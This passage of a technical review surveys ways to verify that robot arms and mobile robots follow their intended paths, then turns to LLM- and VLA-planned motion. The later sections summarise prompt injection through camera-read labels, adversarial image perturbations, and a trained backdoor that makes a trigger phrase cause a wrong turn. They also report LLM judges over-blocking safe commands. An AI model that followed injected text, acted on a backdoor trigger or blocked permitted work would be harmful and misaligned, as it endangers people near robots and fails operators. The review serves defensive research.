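The defence also depends on the second prediction being accurate. This prediction drifts over time, so the system periodically resets it to the usual estimate. A reset during an attack would copy the false position into the prediction. The stability proof covers only a constant scaling factor, but the real factor changes as the arm moves. Command scaling would also not react to C at 91 degrees, because the arm follows its commands and the two predictions agree.

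In *Active Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks in Robotic Manipulators*, Gualandi, Larsson and Papadopoulos point out that weaker commands cannot remove motion energy the arm has already gained. They therefore add virtual damping, in which the motors brake the joints as the score rises. In simulations of a seven-joint Kinova arm, this cut the largest deviation from 0.88 m to 0.45 m.

Another defense uses the arm's spare joint to adopt postures in which the tip moves less easily in the suspected direction of attack. This reduced the deviation to 0.39 m, but it also raised the average of a joint power metric about eightfold in normal operation, because the joints kept moving to adjust the posture. Damping alone achieved most of the reduction in deviation without this increase.

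## Confirming that the robot followed the intended path

Even if a plan clears the post, carries a valid signature and matches its reference trajectory, the arm may not follow it. In the earlier example, the faulty sensor reads 5 degrees too high, so the readings show the arm at C when it has not reached C. To find out where the arm made the hole, an inspector needs evidence about the motion itself.

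### Safe, authentic and faithfully executed

A plan is safe if it respects the limits and the arm hits nothing. It is authentic if it is the plan that the responsible person or planner released for this run, without later changes. The arm executes it faithfully if the joints actually follow it. Each property can fail while the other two hold:

| What happens | Safe? | Authentic? | Faithfully executed? |
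|---|---|---|---|
| C moves to 91° after approval | Yes | No | Yes |
| A worker moves the post into the arm's way after planning | No | Yes | Yes, until the arm hits the post |
| The turning sensor reads 5° too high | Yes | Yes | No |

Trajectory integrity means that the robot's actual motion follows its intended path. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *TAT* as a security property for industrial arms. It limits the total deviation from the authorised motion, which is the alteration to the plan plus the tracking error. The run with C at 91 degrees lacks trajectory integrity because the plan is wrong, and the run with the faulty sensor lacks it because the arm does not follow the plan.

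A robot can follow its intended trajectory and still move unsafely, as the example of the moved post shows. A check of trajectory integrity should cover timing as well as path.

### What remote attestation establishes

In remote attestation, a device sends evidence about its state to another computer, the verifier, which decides whether to accept it. In the simplest form, protected hardware in the device calculates a short fingerprint of the installed program and signs it together with a random number from the verifier, so an intruder cannot reuse an old response. The verifier compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program.

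Checking the fingerprint of a robot's stored program can reveal a changed program but not a changed motion. *OAT* (2018) describes a robotic arm that takes commands from a remote controller. An attacker tampers with a sensor to feed the arm's program harmful input. The stored program stays the same, so its fingerprint is still correct. The controller receives a message that the operation succeeded, which it cannot verify, and may then command other arms to carry out the next steps, causing further damage.

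More advanced methods produce evidence about the program while it runs. Control-flow attestation covers the order in which the program executes its instructions, and data-flow attestation covers how it handles its data. In *ARTO*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this kind on the autopilots of robotic vehicles. It worked against control-flow attacks and attacks that change only data, and was fast enough for real-time use.

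A verifier can learn little about where an arm goes from control flow alone. In the example, the controller runs the same loop about two thousand times whether B has a reach of 0.5 m or 0.8 m. The order of the instructions can be identical even though one plan clears the post and the other hits it. Evidence about the data could reveal the new value of B if the verifier knew the old one, but not the faulty sensor, because the program processes the false reading correctly.

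### Attesting the motion

TAT, a system that Yao and colleagues built at Zhejiang University, represents the robot's intended motion as a Timed Motion Event Graph. It checks the actual motion against this graph using recorded events and joint measurements.

For the example arm, such a graph could contain three events: leaving A at 0 s, passing B at 1 s and reaching C at 2 s. Each event would have an expected angle and reach. Deleting B would remove the second event or make its reach wrong. Halving the segment times would keep the events in the right order but put them 0.5 s apart. Moving C to 91 degrees would leave the times correct but make the last joint angle one degree too large.

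Yao and colleagues built a hardware and software prototype on an open-source arm and ran real task programs on it. TAT used at most 2.30% more memory and 0.14% more execution time. On the example's two-second swing, 0.14% is about 3 ms, so the arm would hardly slow down. They also modified a range of motion-related parameters and report that TAT verified trajectory integrity effectively. The overhead figures don't measure how small a deviation TAT can detect.

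Joint readings can confirm the robot's path only if the joint sensors are accurate. The sensor that reads 5 degrees too high would record 90 degrees at C, as the graph requires, when the true angle was 85. As Shen and colleagues point out, an intruder can also falsify a robot's telemetry (its reports about itself) before any software authenticates it, so the evidence has to come from an independent sensor.

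### Comparing the reported angles with a camera

*ViSTR-GP* uses a camera that the robot's controller cannot influence. The experiment took place at the University of South Carolina, where a six-joint Yaskawa arm assembled and took apart a model rocket. The parts had a tolerance of 2 mm. The camera was mounted overhead and took 30 pictures a second, and each cycle lasted about 21 seconds. The detector works as follows:

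1. Software separates the arm from the background in each picture. A person marks the arm with a few clicks once, and later runs reuse this.
2. A simple model estimates the six joint angles from the arm's outline.
3. The software subtracts these estimates from the angles that the robot reports.
4. A statistical model, fitted to ten normal cycles, predicts what these differences should be at that moment of the cycle. If the actual differences are too unlikely, the detector raises an alarm.

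The last step uses the score

g = (r − m)ᵀ · S⁻¹ · (r − m)

where r is the list of six differences and m is the list that the model expects. S describes how much the differences normally vary and how the joints vary together. An unusual difference therefore counts for more in a joint whose estimates are normally steady.

The camera's estimates had a typical (root mean square) error of 2.79 degrees, less than half that of a neural network tested for comparison. On the example arm at full reach, an error of this size corresponds to 4.4 cm at the tip. The detector can still respond to much smaller changes because part of the error repeats in every cycle, and subtracting m removes that part.

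In the attack tests, the detector received joint angles recorded during a normal cycle while the gripper actually went 5, 1, 0.5 or 0.2 cm too low. At each offset, ViSTR-GP raised more alarms, and raised them sooner, than three simpler detectors. Even at 0.2 and 0.5 cm, its alarms began almost immediately.

The smallest deviation tested was therefore 2 mm, but this may overstate the camera's sensitivity. The pictures were 640 pixels wide, so if they covered 1.3 m, one pixel would correspond to about 2 mm, and a small downward shift is hard to see from above. The subtle attacks also mainly changed the gripper's final position, so it is odd that the alarms began so early. The recorded angles may have been slightly out of sync with the arm, which would cause an alarm without any displacement. A replay with the gripper in the correct place could have tested this, but none was included. The alarms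 would be justified in either case, since the reported angles were false.

The false-alarm rate was 0.5% per picture. That is about three false alarms per cycle, or 540 an hour, so a factory could not stop the arm at every alarm. Waiting for several alarms in a row would help, but it would add a short delay. The detector also needs recalibration if somebody moves the camera, and it is less accurate if something blocks the view. The experiment covered only one robot and one task.

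ViSTR-GP compares the camera's estimate with the reported angles, not with the plan. If C moves to 91 degrees and the robot reports 91 accurately, the two match and the detector raises no alarm. A comparison with a reference trajectory would reveal this change. The camera is still needed to catch false reports, which it can do only when the deviation is large enough for it to detect.

### Identifying movements by sound

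Other physical signals can provide independent evidence. *Fingerprinting Movements of Industrial Robots for Replay Attack Detection* (Pu, He and colleagues, 2022) uses a robot's power consumption. Measuring power consumption requires extra hardware, whereas a microphone can simply be placed near the robot.

In *WaveVerif*, Erdogan, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) recorded a small desktop arm with a smartphone or other microphone placed 30 cm to 1 m away. They cut the recordings into one-second pieces and measured features of each piece, such as its loudness and mix of frequencies. They then trained four kinds of classifier to recognise seven types of movement, one for each of the three axes and each combination of axes.

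In the baseline test, the arm moved 1 mm at a time at 12.5 mm/s. The classifiers identified 80 to 85% of the movements correctly, compared with about 14% for random guessing among seven equally common types. Precision and recall were at least 95% for movements along a single horizontal axis, but only 54 to 74% for movements that combined one horizontal direction with the vertical.

The team also tested four complete tasks: pushing, pulling, packing, and picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. The classifiers recognised 74 to 86% of the recordings of these tasks. Even the most accurate classifier mislabelled about a fifth of the correct pick-and-place recordings, and each error would be a false alarm if the factory treated every mismatch as an attack.

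There is no smallest detectable deviation to compare with the camera's 2 mm, because the classifier identifies the type of movement and not where it ends. The 1 mm in the baseline test is the length of the whole movement. The method would probably accept a swing to 91 degrees in place of one to 90, since both are the same type of movement. It is better suited to detecting that the arm pushed an object when it should have packed it. Erdogan and colleagues tested only normal movements, with no altered commands. They kept the microphone within a metre because the arm was so quiet, and a factory hall with several machines running would be a harder setting.

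### Robots that observe one another

A warehouse with many mobile robots may not have a camera for every aisle, but the robots carry their own sensors. In many such systems, a central computer plans all the routes, and each robot reports its position as it moves. In a plan-deviation attack, an intruder steers one robot off its route, perhaps into an area where people work, while the robot keeps reporting the planned positions.

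*Resilience of Multi-Robot Systems to Physical Masquerade Attacks*, by Wardega, Tron and Li, describes a defence that plans routes so that the robots pass near one another at set times and places. Each robot reports which others it detects. If a robot is not seen when planned, or is seen where it should not be, the central computer detects the deviation.

Ordinary routes rarely provide enough sightings. In simulations on small grids without obstacles, an average of more than 90% of conventional plans let an intruder steer a robot into a forbidden square without disrupting any expected sighting. On larger grids with obstacles, the figure was over 95%. Both figures are for an intruder who knows every robot's route, which is the worst case for the defender.

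Yang and Tron (2024), in *Enhancing Security in Multi-Robot Systems through Co-Observation Planning*, calculated where the sightings have to take place. Suppose other robots detect a robot at position q₁ at time t₁ and at position q₂ at time t₂. If its top speed is v, it can have visited a point p in between only if

distance(q₁, p) + distance(p, q₂) ≤ v · (t₂ − t₁)

The points that satisfy this condition form an ellipse with the two sightings as its foci. If the ellipse does not touch a forbidden area, the robot cannot have entered that area and still reached the location of the second sighting on time.

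For example, if a robot with a top speed of 0.5 m/s is sighted at two points 4 m apart, 10 s apart in time, it can travel at most 5 m between the sightings, which leaves 1 m for a detour. The ellipse of reachable points extends 1.5 m to either side of the straight line between the sightings, so a forbidden area 2 m from the line is out of reach. If the second sighting came after 20 s, the ellipse would extend 4.6 m to either side, and the robot could visit the area unnoticed.

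The planner searches for the latest point on the route where the next sighting can occur with the ellipse still clear of every forbidden area. It does the same backward from the end of the route, and repeats the search until sightings cover the whole route. The top speed must be the motors' physical limit, because an intruder could raise a limit set in software. If the robot in the example could physically reach 0.6 m/s, the ellipse for the 10-second interval would extend 2.2 m to the side and include the forbidden area.

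### What the sightings cost

The robots may have to travel further to meet. Wardega, Tron and Li noted a trade-off between security and total distance, and gave the secured plans five extra time steps to finish. Robots with destinations in different rooms had to travel together for significant distances. The researchers left measuring the extra travel systematically to future work.

Secure routes are also hard to compute. On 50 grids of 5 by 5 squares with two robots each, the software found a secure plan for 36. The ordinary plan was already secure for another 12, and the software ran out of time on the remaining two. With five robots on grids of 15 by 15 squares, it found a secure plan in 7 of 50 cases and reached the two-hour limit in the other 43.

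Sometimes no secure plan exists without extra checkpoints or robots. Yang and Tron planned routes for three robots exploring a 10 by 10 m area with two forbidden zones. They found a secure plan only after adding an extra checkpoint, such as a fixed security camera, and the robots then left one corner unexplored. The other solution was to add robots that move between the routes to provide the sightings, while the original robots keep to their best routes. Two additional robots were too few, but three were enough, and the robots explored much more of the area.

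Unexpected jobs can also disrupt the schedule. In *Distributed Online Task Assignment via Inexact ADMM for unplanned online tasks*, Yang and Tron (2025) assign a small team to each route. One robot always stays on the planned route and keeps its appointments. Another may leave for a new job only if the software can verify that it will rejoin in time and cannot reach a forbidden area on the way. They tested this in simulation.

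*HoLA Robots* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) describes another approach, in which the central computer sends the robots only the next part of each route. An intruder who controls a robot then cannot rule out that another robot will be near the forbidden area. The computer sends as many steps as it can while preserving this uncertainty. For 100 robots, checking that the intruder would remain uncertain took no more than two minutes on one processor core.

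The method also covers several compromised robots, as long as they cannot coordinate. Its guarantee applies to an intruder who deviates only when certain of staying hidden, so one who accepts the risk of detection could still send the robot into the forbidden area.

### How late the evidence arrives

| Method | What it relies on | Earliest detection | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAT | Correct joint readings, an intact attestation system and the right event graph | When the evidence reaches the verifier | The next step of the job, if that step waits for the result |
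| ViSTR-GP | An untouched camera, a clear view and representative normal cycles | After one picture, or several if the alarm needs confirmation | Further motion, if the alarm stops the arm |
| WaveVerif | A clean recording and a classifier trained on the right movements | After about one second of sound | Further steps, if the movement is of the wrong type |
| Mutual observation | Truthful reports from the other robots and a correct top speed | At the next planned sighting | Later visits; the present one only if the risk of detection deters the intruder |

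Comparing a plan with a reference can stop it before the arm moves if it is wrong. But these methods need some motion to measure, so their usefulness depends on how quickly harm follows once the arm starts moving.

In the plan without B, the arm hits the post after 0.92 s. Even if the base brakes at its limit of 6 rad/s², an alarm has to trigger the braking within about 0.85 s of the start. The reach is already wrong by 5 cm after 0.125 s, so a monitor that compared trustworthy joint readings with a reference trajectory during the motion would have plenty of time to raise the alarm. A classifier that needs one second of sound would give its first result after the collision. A report at the end of the swing would come more than a second too late.

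Mutual observation has the same weakness on a longer timescale. In the example with sightings 10 s apart, a robot could enter a forbidden area soon after the first sighting, and nobody would know until it missed the second. If there are people in that area, the area also needs its own sensors and a way to stop the robot.

Late evidence is much more useful against small defects. If C moves to 91 degrees, a check at the end of each cycle comes too late for the first hole, but the factory can set that part aside and stop the arm before it drills the next one. The check can also protect other machines. *OAT* describes a case in which the controller starts the next arm because it accepts an unverified success message. If the controller waited for evidence of the motion, the first arm's error would not spread to the second, though every step would take a little longer.

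## When an AI model produces the waypoints

A factory that drills the same hole all day can store a reference trajectory and compare every run with it. A robot that uses an AI model to plan each job from an instruction and a camera image usually has no such reference, because the model produces a new motion each time. The planner that the operator authorised may also produce a harmful plan.

### From an instruction to a motion

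Language models mostly work with goals. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model receives an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" and information about the scene, then breaks the job into a sequence of actions. Translation software turns these into function calls, scripts or motor commands. After each action, the model receives the outcome and can correct its plan.

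A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into small arm movements. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes several designs, including models that produce actions as tokens, the way a language model produces text, and models such as π0.5 that gradually turn random numbers into actions. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) ran π0.5 with ten actions per call and 20 actions a second, so each call covered half a second of motion.

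These plans can differ for the same job. Huang and colleagues note that a robot may behave differently when told to "grab" a ball instead of "pick up" the same ball. If a model planned the example arm's swing, it might draw the arm in to 0.5 m one day and 0.45 m the next. Both plans clear the post, but a check that allows only a narrow tube around the first would reject the second.

Someone can change the model's output on its way to the robot, manipulate the model's input, or plant a fault in the model during training. Only the first produces an altered trajectory in the strict sense. In the other two cases, the model itself generates the harmful plan, so the plan carries a valid signature.

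### Output changed in transit

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* analyses a robot that relies on a language model in the cloud. A nearby server receives the plan from the cloud, converts it into commands and sends them to the robot over a wireless link. An intruder on the network could change the plan before it reaches the server or the commands before they reach the robot. *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (2026) considers a similar intruder, who overwrites or delays messages until vehicles leave their permitted area or stop. One of its defences hides a watermark in the delays between packets to expose false commands.

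The first of these is a threat analysis without robot trials. The 2022 experiment by Carr and colleagues is still relevant to the physical effect, because an arm follows a false joint position whichever program wrote the original. Signatures therefore protect a model's output just as well as any other plan, but they have to cover both the connection from the cloud to the server and the one from the server to the robot. If only the server signs, it will also sign a plan that somebody changed before it reached the server.

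### A model misled by its input

In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) simulated a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3, reading labels with its camera. A language model interprets the text and sends the robot to zone A or zone B. Dorzhiev added one of three misleading texts to a label that should have sent the robot to zone A, and tested each text 100 times with each of five models. The robot drove to zone B in 83.5% of the 1,500 runs.

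Two of the five models failed in every run. Two others ignored an open request to disregard their instructions but always followed texts that imitated the system's own message format. The fifth failed in 61 to 99% of runs, depending on the text. Each model received the same three texts repeatedly, with settings meant to produce the same answer each time, so the results are less informative than the large number of runs suggests. Other wordings could work better or worse.

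Dorzhiev also replaced the robot's distance readings with false ones. In all 90 attack runs with one model, the robot turned or stopped as if the false readings were real. In one version of the attack, the way ahead was clear, but the robot stopped because the other seven directions appeared blocked. Dorzhiev acknowledges that an intruder with this access could have sent drive commands directly. False readings are harder to spot afterwards, because the log shows a robot reacting sensibly to obstacles.

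Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, misled π0.5 with almost invisible changes to its camera images. The model starts with random numbers and improves them in five steps:

next version = current version + step size × v

where v is a direction that the model calculates from the image, the instruction and the current version. The attack pushes v off course at every step as well as changing the final action. It needs full access to the model's internals and recalculates the image changes each time the robot replans.

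On a simulated manipulation task, the success rate fell by 98 percentage points when each pixel could change by up to 3/255 of its range, and by 38 points at 1/255. Random noise at the higher level had no effect. On two other tasks, the smallest changes lowered success by only 2 and 5 points. Pan and colleagues used eight or nine random seeds per condition and reported three trials per seed, but the results for individual seeds are multiples of one fifth, which suggests five trials. They measured how far the commanded actions shifted but not collisions or forces, so the study doesn't show how dangerous the failures are.

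### A fault trained into the model

Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, fine-tuned four language models to convert instructions into drive commands. Of about 800 training examples, 300 paired an ordinary phrase in the instruction with a left turn, whatever the user had asked for. They tested the models in a ROS 2 simulation and on a small robot car.

The robot made the wrong turn in about 83% of the commands that contained the phrase, while over 93% of normal commands still worked. In Xie and Wei-Kocsis's sample data, "forward" means 1 m/s for one second, and the false command is a turn at 1.57 rad/s for one second. A robot that should have moved forward one metre would instead turn 90 degrees on the spot. Xie and Wei-Kocsis do not give the number of trials, so the precision of these percentages is unclear.

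The fault worked only when the training examples contained commands in the exact format that the robot executes. When the examples changed only an intermediate sentence such as "turn left", the model's final command usually still followed the user's instruction. Similarly, Huang and colleagues note that many attacks through the input fail because the resulting plan contains logical errors or calls functions that the robot does not have.

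A format check would not catch the false turn, since the command is well formed and the speed is ordinary. A test drive that never encounters the trigger can also miss the turn, as with the hidden fault near the charging station in the study by Younesi and colleagues.

### Which checks still work

| Check | With AI-generated waypoints |
|---|---|
| Mechanical limits | Works unchanged |
| Collisions | Works unchanged if there is a map, but has to run again for every new group of actions |
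| Distance from people | Works unchanged, because it uses the measured motion |
| Authenticated messages | Reveals changes in transit, but not a misled or faulty model |
| Reference trajectory | Usually unavailable; a statement of the task has to replace it |

Short plans make the collision check harder. Suppose a model plans the example arm's motion half a second at a time, and one group of actions turns the arm at full reach from 17.5 to 40 degrees. The arm doesn't hit the post during this motion, because it would touch it only at 41.4 degrees. But at 40 degrees the arm is still turning at 0.785 rad/s and needs another 2.9 degrees to stop, so it can't avoid the collision. The checker therefore has to test each group with a stop added at the end, as the planner ARMTD does.

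None of the physical checks would have kept Dorzhiev's robot out of zone B if the route was clear. To reject that motion, a checker must be given the job's location, zone A.

### A geometric filter behind the model

Agarwal and Raghunathan placed a control barrier filter between π0.5 and the arm. A vision model identifies the object the arm must not touch, and a depth camera measures it. The filter encloses the object in one ellipsoid and the gripper, wrist and forearm in five more. It corrects π0.5's actions to keep the arm's ellipsoids away from the object's, and follows the object if it moves. π0.5 does not need to be retrained, and 99% of the filter's calculations took no more than 2.2 ms.

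| Six simulated conditions, average | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Object disturbed | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Recorded contact between arm and object | 53.9% | 13.2% |
| Task completed | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Task completed without disturbing the object | 29.4% | 50.4% |

In tests on a real SO-101, a small desktop arm, the robot touched the object in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it. The reduction in contact is useful but falls far short of the guarantee that LARC gives for a fixed, accurately mapped obstacle. Even when the filter had the object's exact shape and motion, the simulated arm disturbed the object in 18% of episodes in one condition. The filter has no ellipsoids for the elbow and upper arm. If it finds no safe correction, it executes the original action, whereas a safety controller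 should stop the arm.

Agarwal and Raghunathan did not attack the model. An attack on the images might also affect the filter, because the model and the filter relied on the same external camera in the real-arm test. Giving the filter an independent sensor would make it less likely that both fail together.

*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) applies a filter to a whole group of actions at once, because correcting each action separately works poorly with these models. In a real-world case study, the arm went around a fragile bottle and finished its task. Both filters protect an object that the system has identified, but neither checks whether the arm is doing the right task.

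### Stating the task

A task statement can specify the result and leave the choice of route to the model. For the example arm, it might require one hole drilled at 90 degrees and a reach of 0.9 m, to within 5 mm. The model could choose any safe path around the post, but a plan ending at 91 degrees would fail because the hole would be 16 mm out of place.

In *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), the operator signs such a statement, which specifies the permitted robot, actions, objects, regions and times. Fixed rules check each proposed action against it, and a separate check covers physical safety. The rules also track where information came from. If a hospital robot has to take medicine to station 101 and its camera picks up a notice redirecting deliveries to station 103, the notice cannot change the destination. A person would have to sign a new task.

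In 240 attack trials, two language models proposed an unauthorised action 109 times, and the rules rejected all 109. No robot or simulator carried out the plans. The perfect rejection rate is not very surprising, because an action outside an explicit list of permitted actions is easy to reject. Writing the list is harder, because it must be narrow enough to exclude harmful actions but broad enough to let the robot work round an unexpected obstacle. If a language model fills in the list from a spoken request, the operator has to read it carefully before signing.

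### Checking commands before planning

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which checks the user's command before any planning. A language model lists possible hazards in the task, the surroundings and the person receiving help. SafeGate matches each hazard to a template written by people, then applies fixed rules to authorise the command, reject it or ask for more information. If it authorises the command, it also produces conditions that the plan must satisfy. It checks these conditions before execution and after each action, and halts the robot if one fails.

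The team compared SafeGate with two language models that judged the commands directly and two earlier systems based on constraints:

| Method | Unsafe commands authorised, of 100 | Safe commands blocked, of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0 | 73 |
| SELP | 26 | 12 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 |

SafeGate also used GPT-4o to list the hazards, so the drop from 40 blocked commands to 6 comes from how the system uses the model. With no failures in 100 cases, the true failure rate could still be around 3%. SafeGate did worse on ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask for clarification. It did so for 28% of them, compared with 91% for GPT-4o alone.

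The fixed rules also depend on the model's list of hazards. They authorise a command unless they find a reason to stop it, so they won't stop a command because of a hazard that the model left out. Someone could exploit this by misleading the model. The team gives no figures for delay.

### A second model that reads the plan

PROTEA, by Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), uses a language model to judge household plans made of actions such as "walk", "grab" and "pour". Some plans are harmful even though each step looks harmless. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, move the cup to a table and later serve coffee in it. PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the description of the home, then judges one action at a time while recording what has changed.

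Altaweel and colleagues inserted harmful actions into ordinary plans and tested whether six models could detect them. When the models read the whole plan at once, they caught between 51% and 96% of the harmful plans, and at least 90% of each model's alarms were correct. Judging step by step helped the weaker models catch more, but made three of the stronger ones raise more false alarms. False alarms rose from 7% to 31% of Grok-3-mini's alarms, while the share of harmful plans it caught hardly changed. The models objected to harmless actions such as walking toward a bin, because they expected the robot to throw something valuable away.

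Harmful plans are presumably rare in a real home, so a larger share of the alarms would be false there. The step-by-step method also needs up to two model calls per action, one to judge it and one to update the record, so a ten-step plan can take 20 calls. Altaweel and colleagues do not report how long this takes.

### Rules that depend on the possible harm

Ranathunga, Fernando and Rea (2026), in *When Agents Control Robots*, propose a zero-trust policy model called ZTPM. Zero trust means that the system checks every request, even one from an approved program. ZTPM has 25 types of rule, covering who issued a request, what information the model used, and what the robot may do. It also gives each action an impact tier from 0 to 4:

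tier = max(tier of the tool, tier of the settings, tier of the surroundings)

The example arm's swing might be tier 1 in an empty cell and tier 3 with a person at C. A tier 3 action requires a person's approval, and the system blocks it if nobody answers in time. The system blocks a tier 4 action unless two people have authorised it. ZTPM also checks sequences, because movements that are each permitted can together cause a collision, as in the earlier example of a message containing only C.

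To test whether language models adjust a robot's speed to the risk, researchers asked a system controlling a Universal Robots UR3e to sweep the robot's arm across the workspace. The workspace was empty, held a fragile object, or had a person standing 0.5 m from the robot's base. They ran each condition ten times with each of two models. One model, Gemma 4, chose about 0.5 rad/s every time, even with the person there. A separation monitor would still limit how fast the arm could approach the person.

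This experiment supports placing limits outside the model, but it did not test whether ZTPM can stop attacks. Ranathunga and colleagues assessed that by analysis, which gives no false rejection rate. For tier 3 actions, the delay would depend mainly on how quickly a person responds.

### Fixed rules or a second model

Fixed rules can check commands faster than a language model can. Xie and Wei-Kocsis added a second language model that compared each drive command with the user's instruction. This reduced the wrong turns from 83% to about 20% with little effect on normal commands, but the total delay rose from under one second to eight or nine. The example arm could complete its swing four times in that time. Such a delay may be acceptable before a long task, but not before every half-second of motion. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter is fast enough to check each action.

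Rules also produce the same result for the same input, and people can inspect them. But they only catch problems that somebody anticipated. Dorzhiev tested a filter that first used rules to look for suspicious words and patterns, then sent doubtful messages to a second model. It stopped all the known attacks, but reworded ones got through in 58 of 570 trials. All 58 came from two of the 19 wordings, which the rules had passed as clean, so the second model never received them.

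That filter blocked none of 20 harmless commands, but each command mentioned only one zone. One of the filter's rules blocks any message that mentions both zones, so it would presumably block a legitimate request to carry something from zone A to zone B.

The best argument for using a second model as a judge is that it can detect harm that no written rule covers, such as serving coffee in a cup that held bleach. The judges in these experiments were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may make fewer errors. But even a more accurate judge is not independent of the planner if both use the same label or camera image, because the same false information can cause both to make errors.

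The evidence favours letting fixed rules decide whether a motion is allowed, and using a second model beforehand to block the task or raise a question. For the example arm, a collision check would reject the plan without B, and a check against a signed target would reject 91 degrees. If someone had clamped the wrong panel, both checks would accept the plan, but a model that compared a picture of the panel with the work order might catch the mistake. If that model were misled, it could delay the work, but it could not authorise a motion that the rules forbid.
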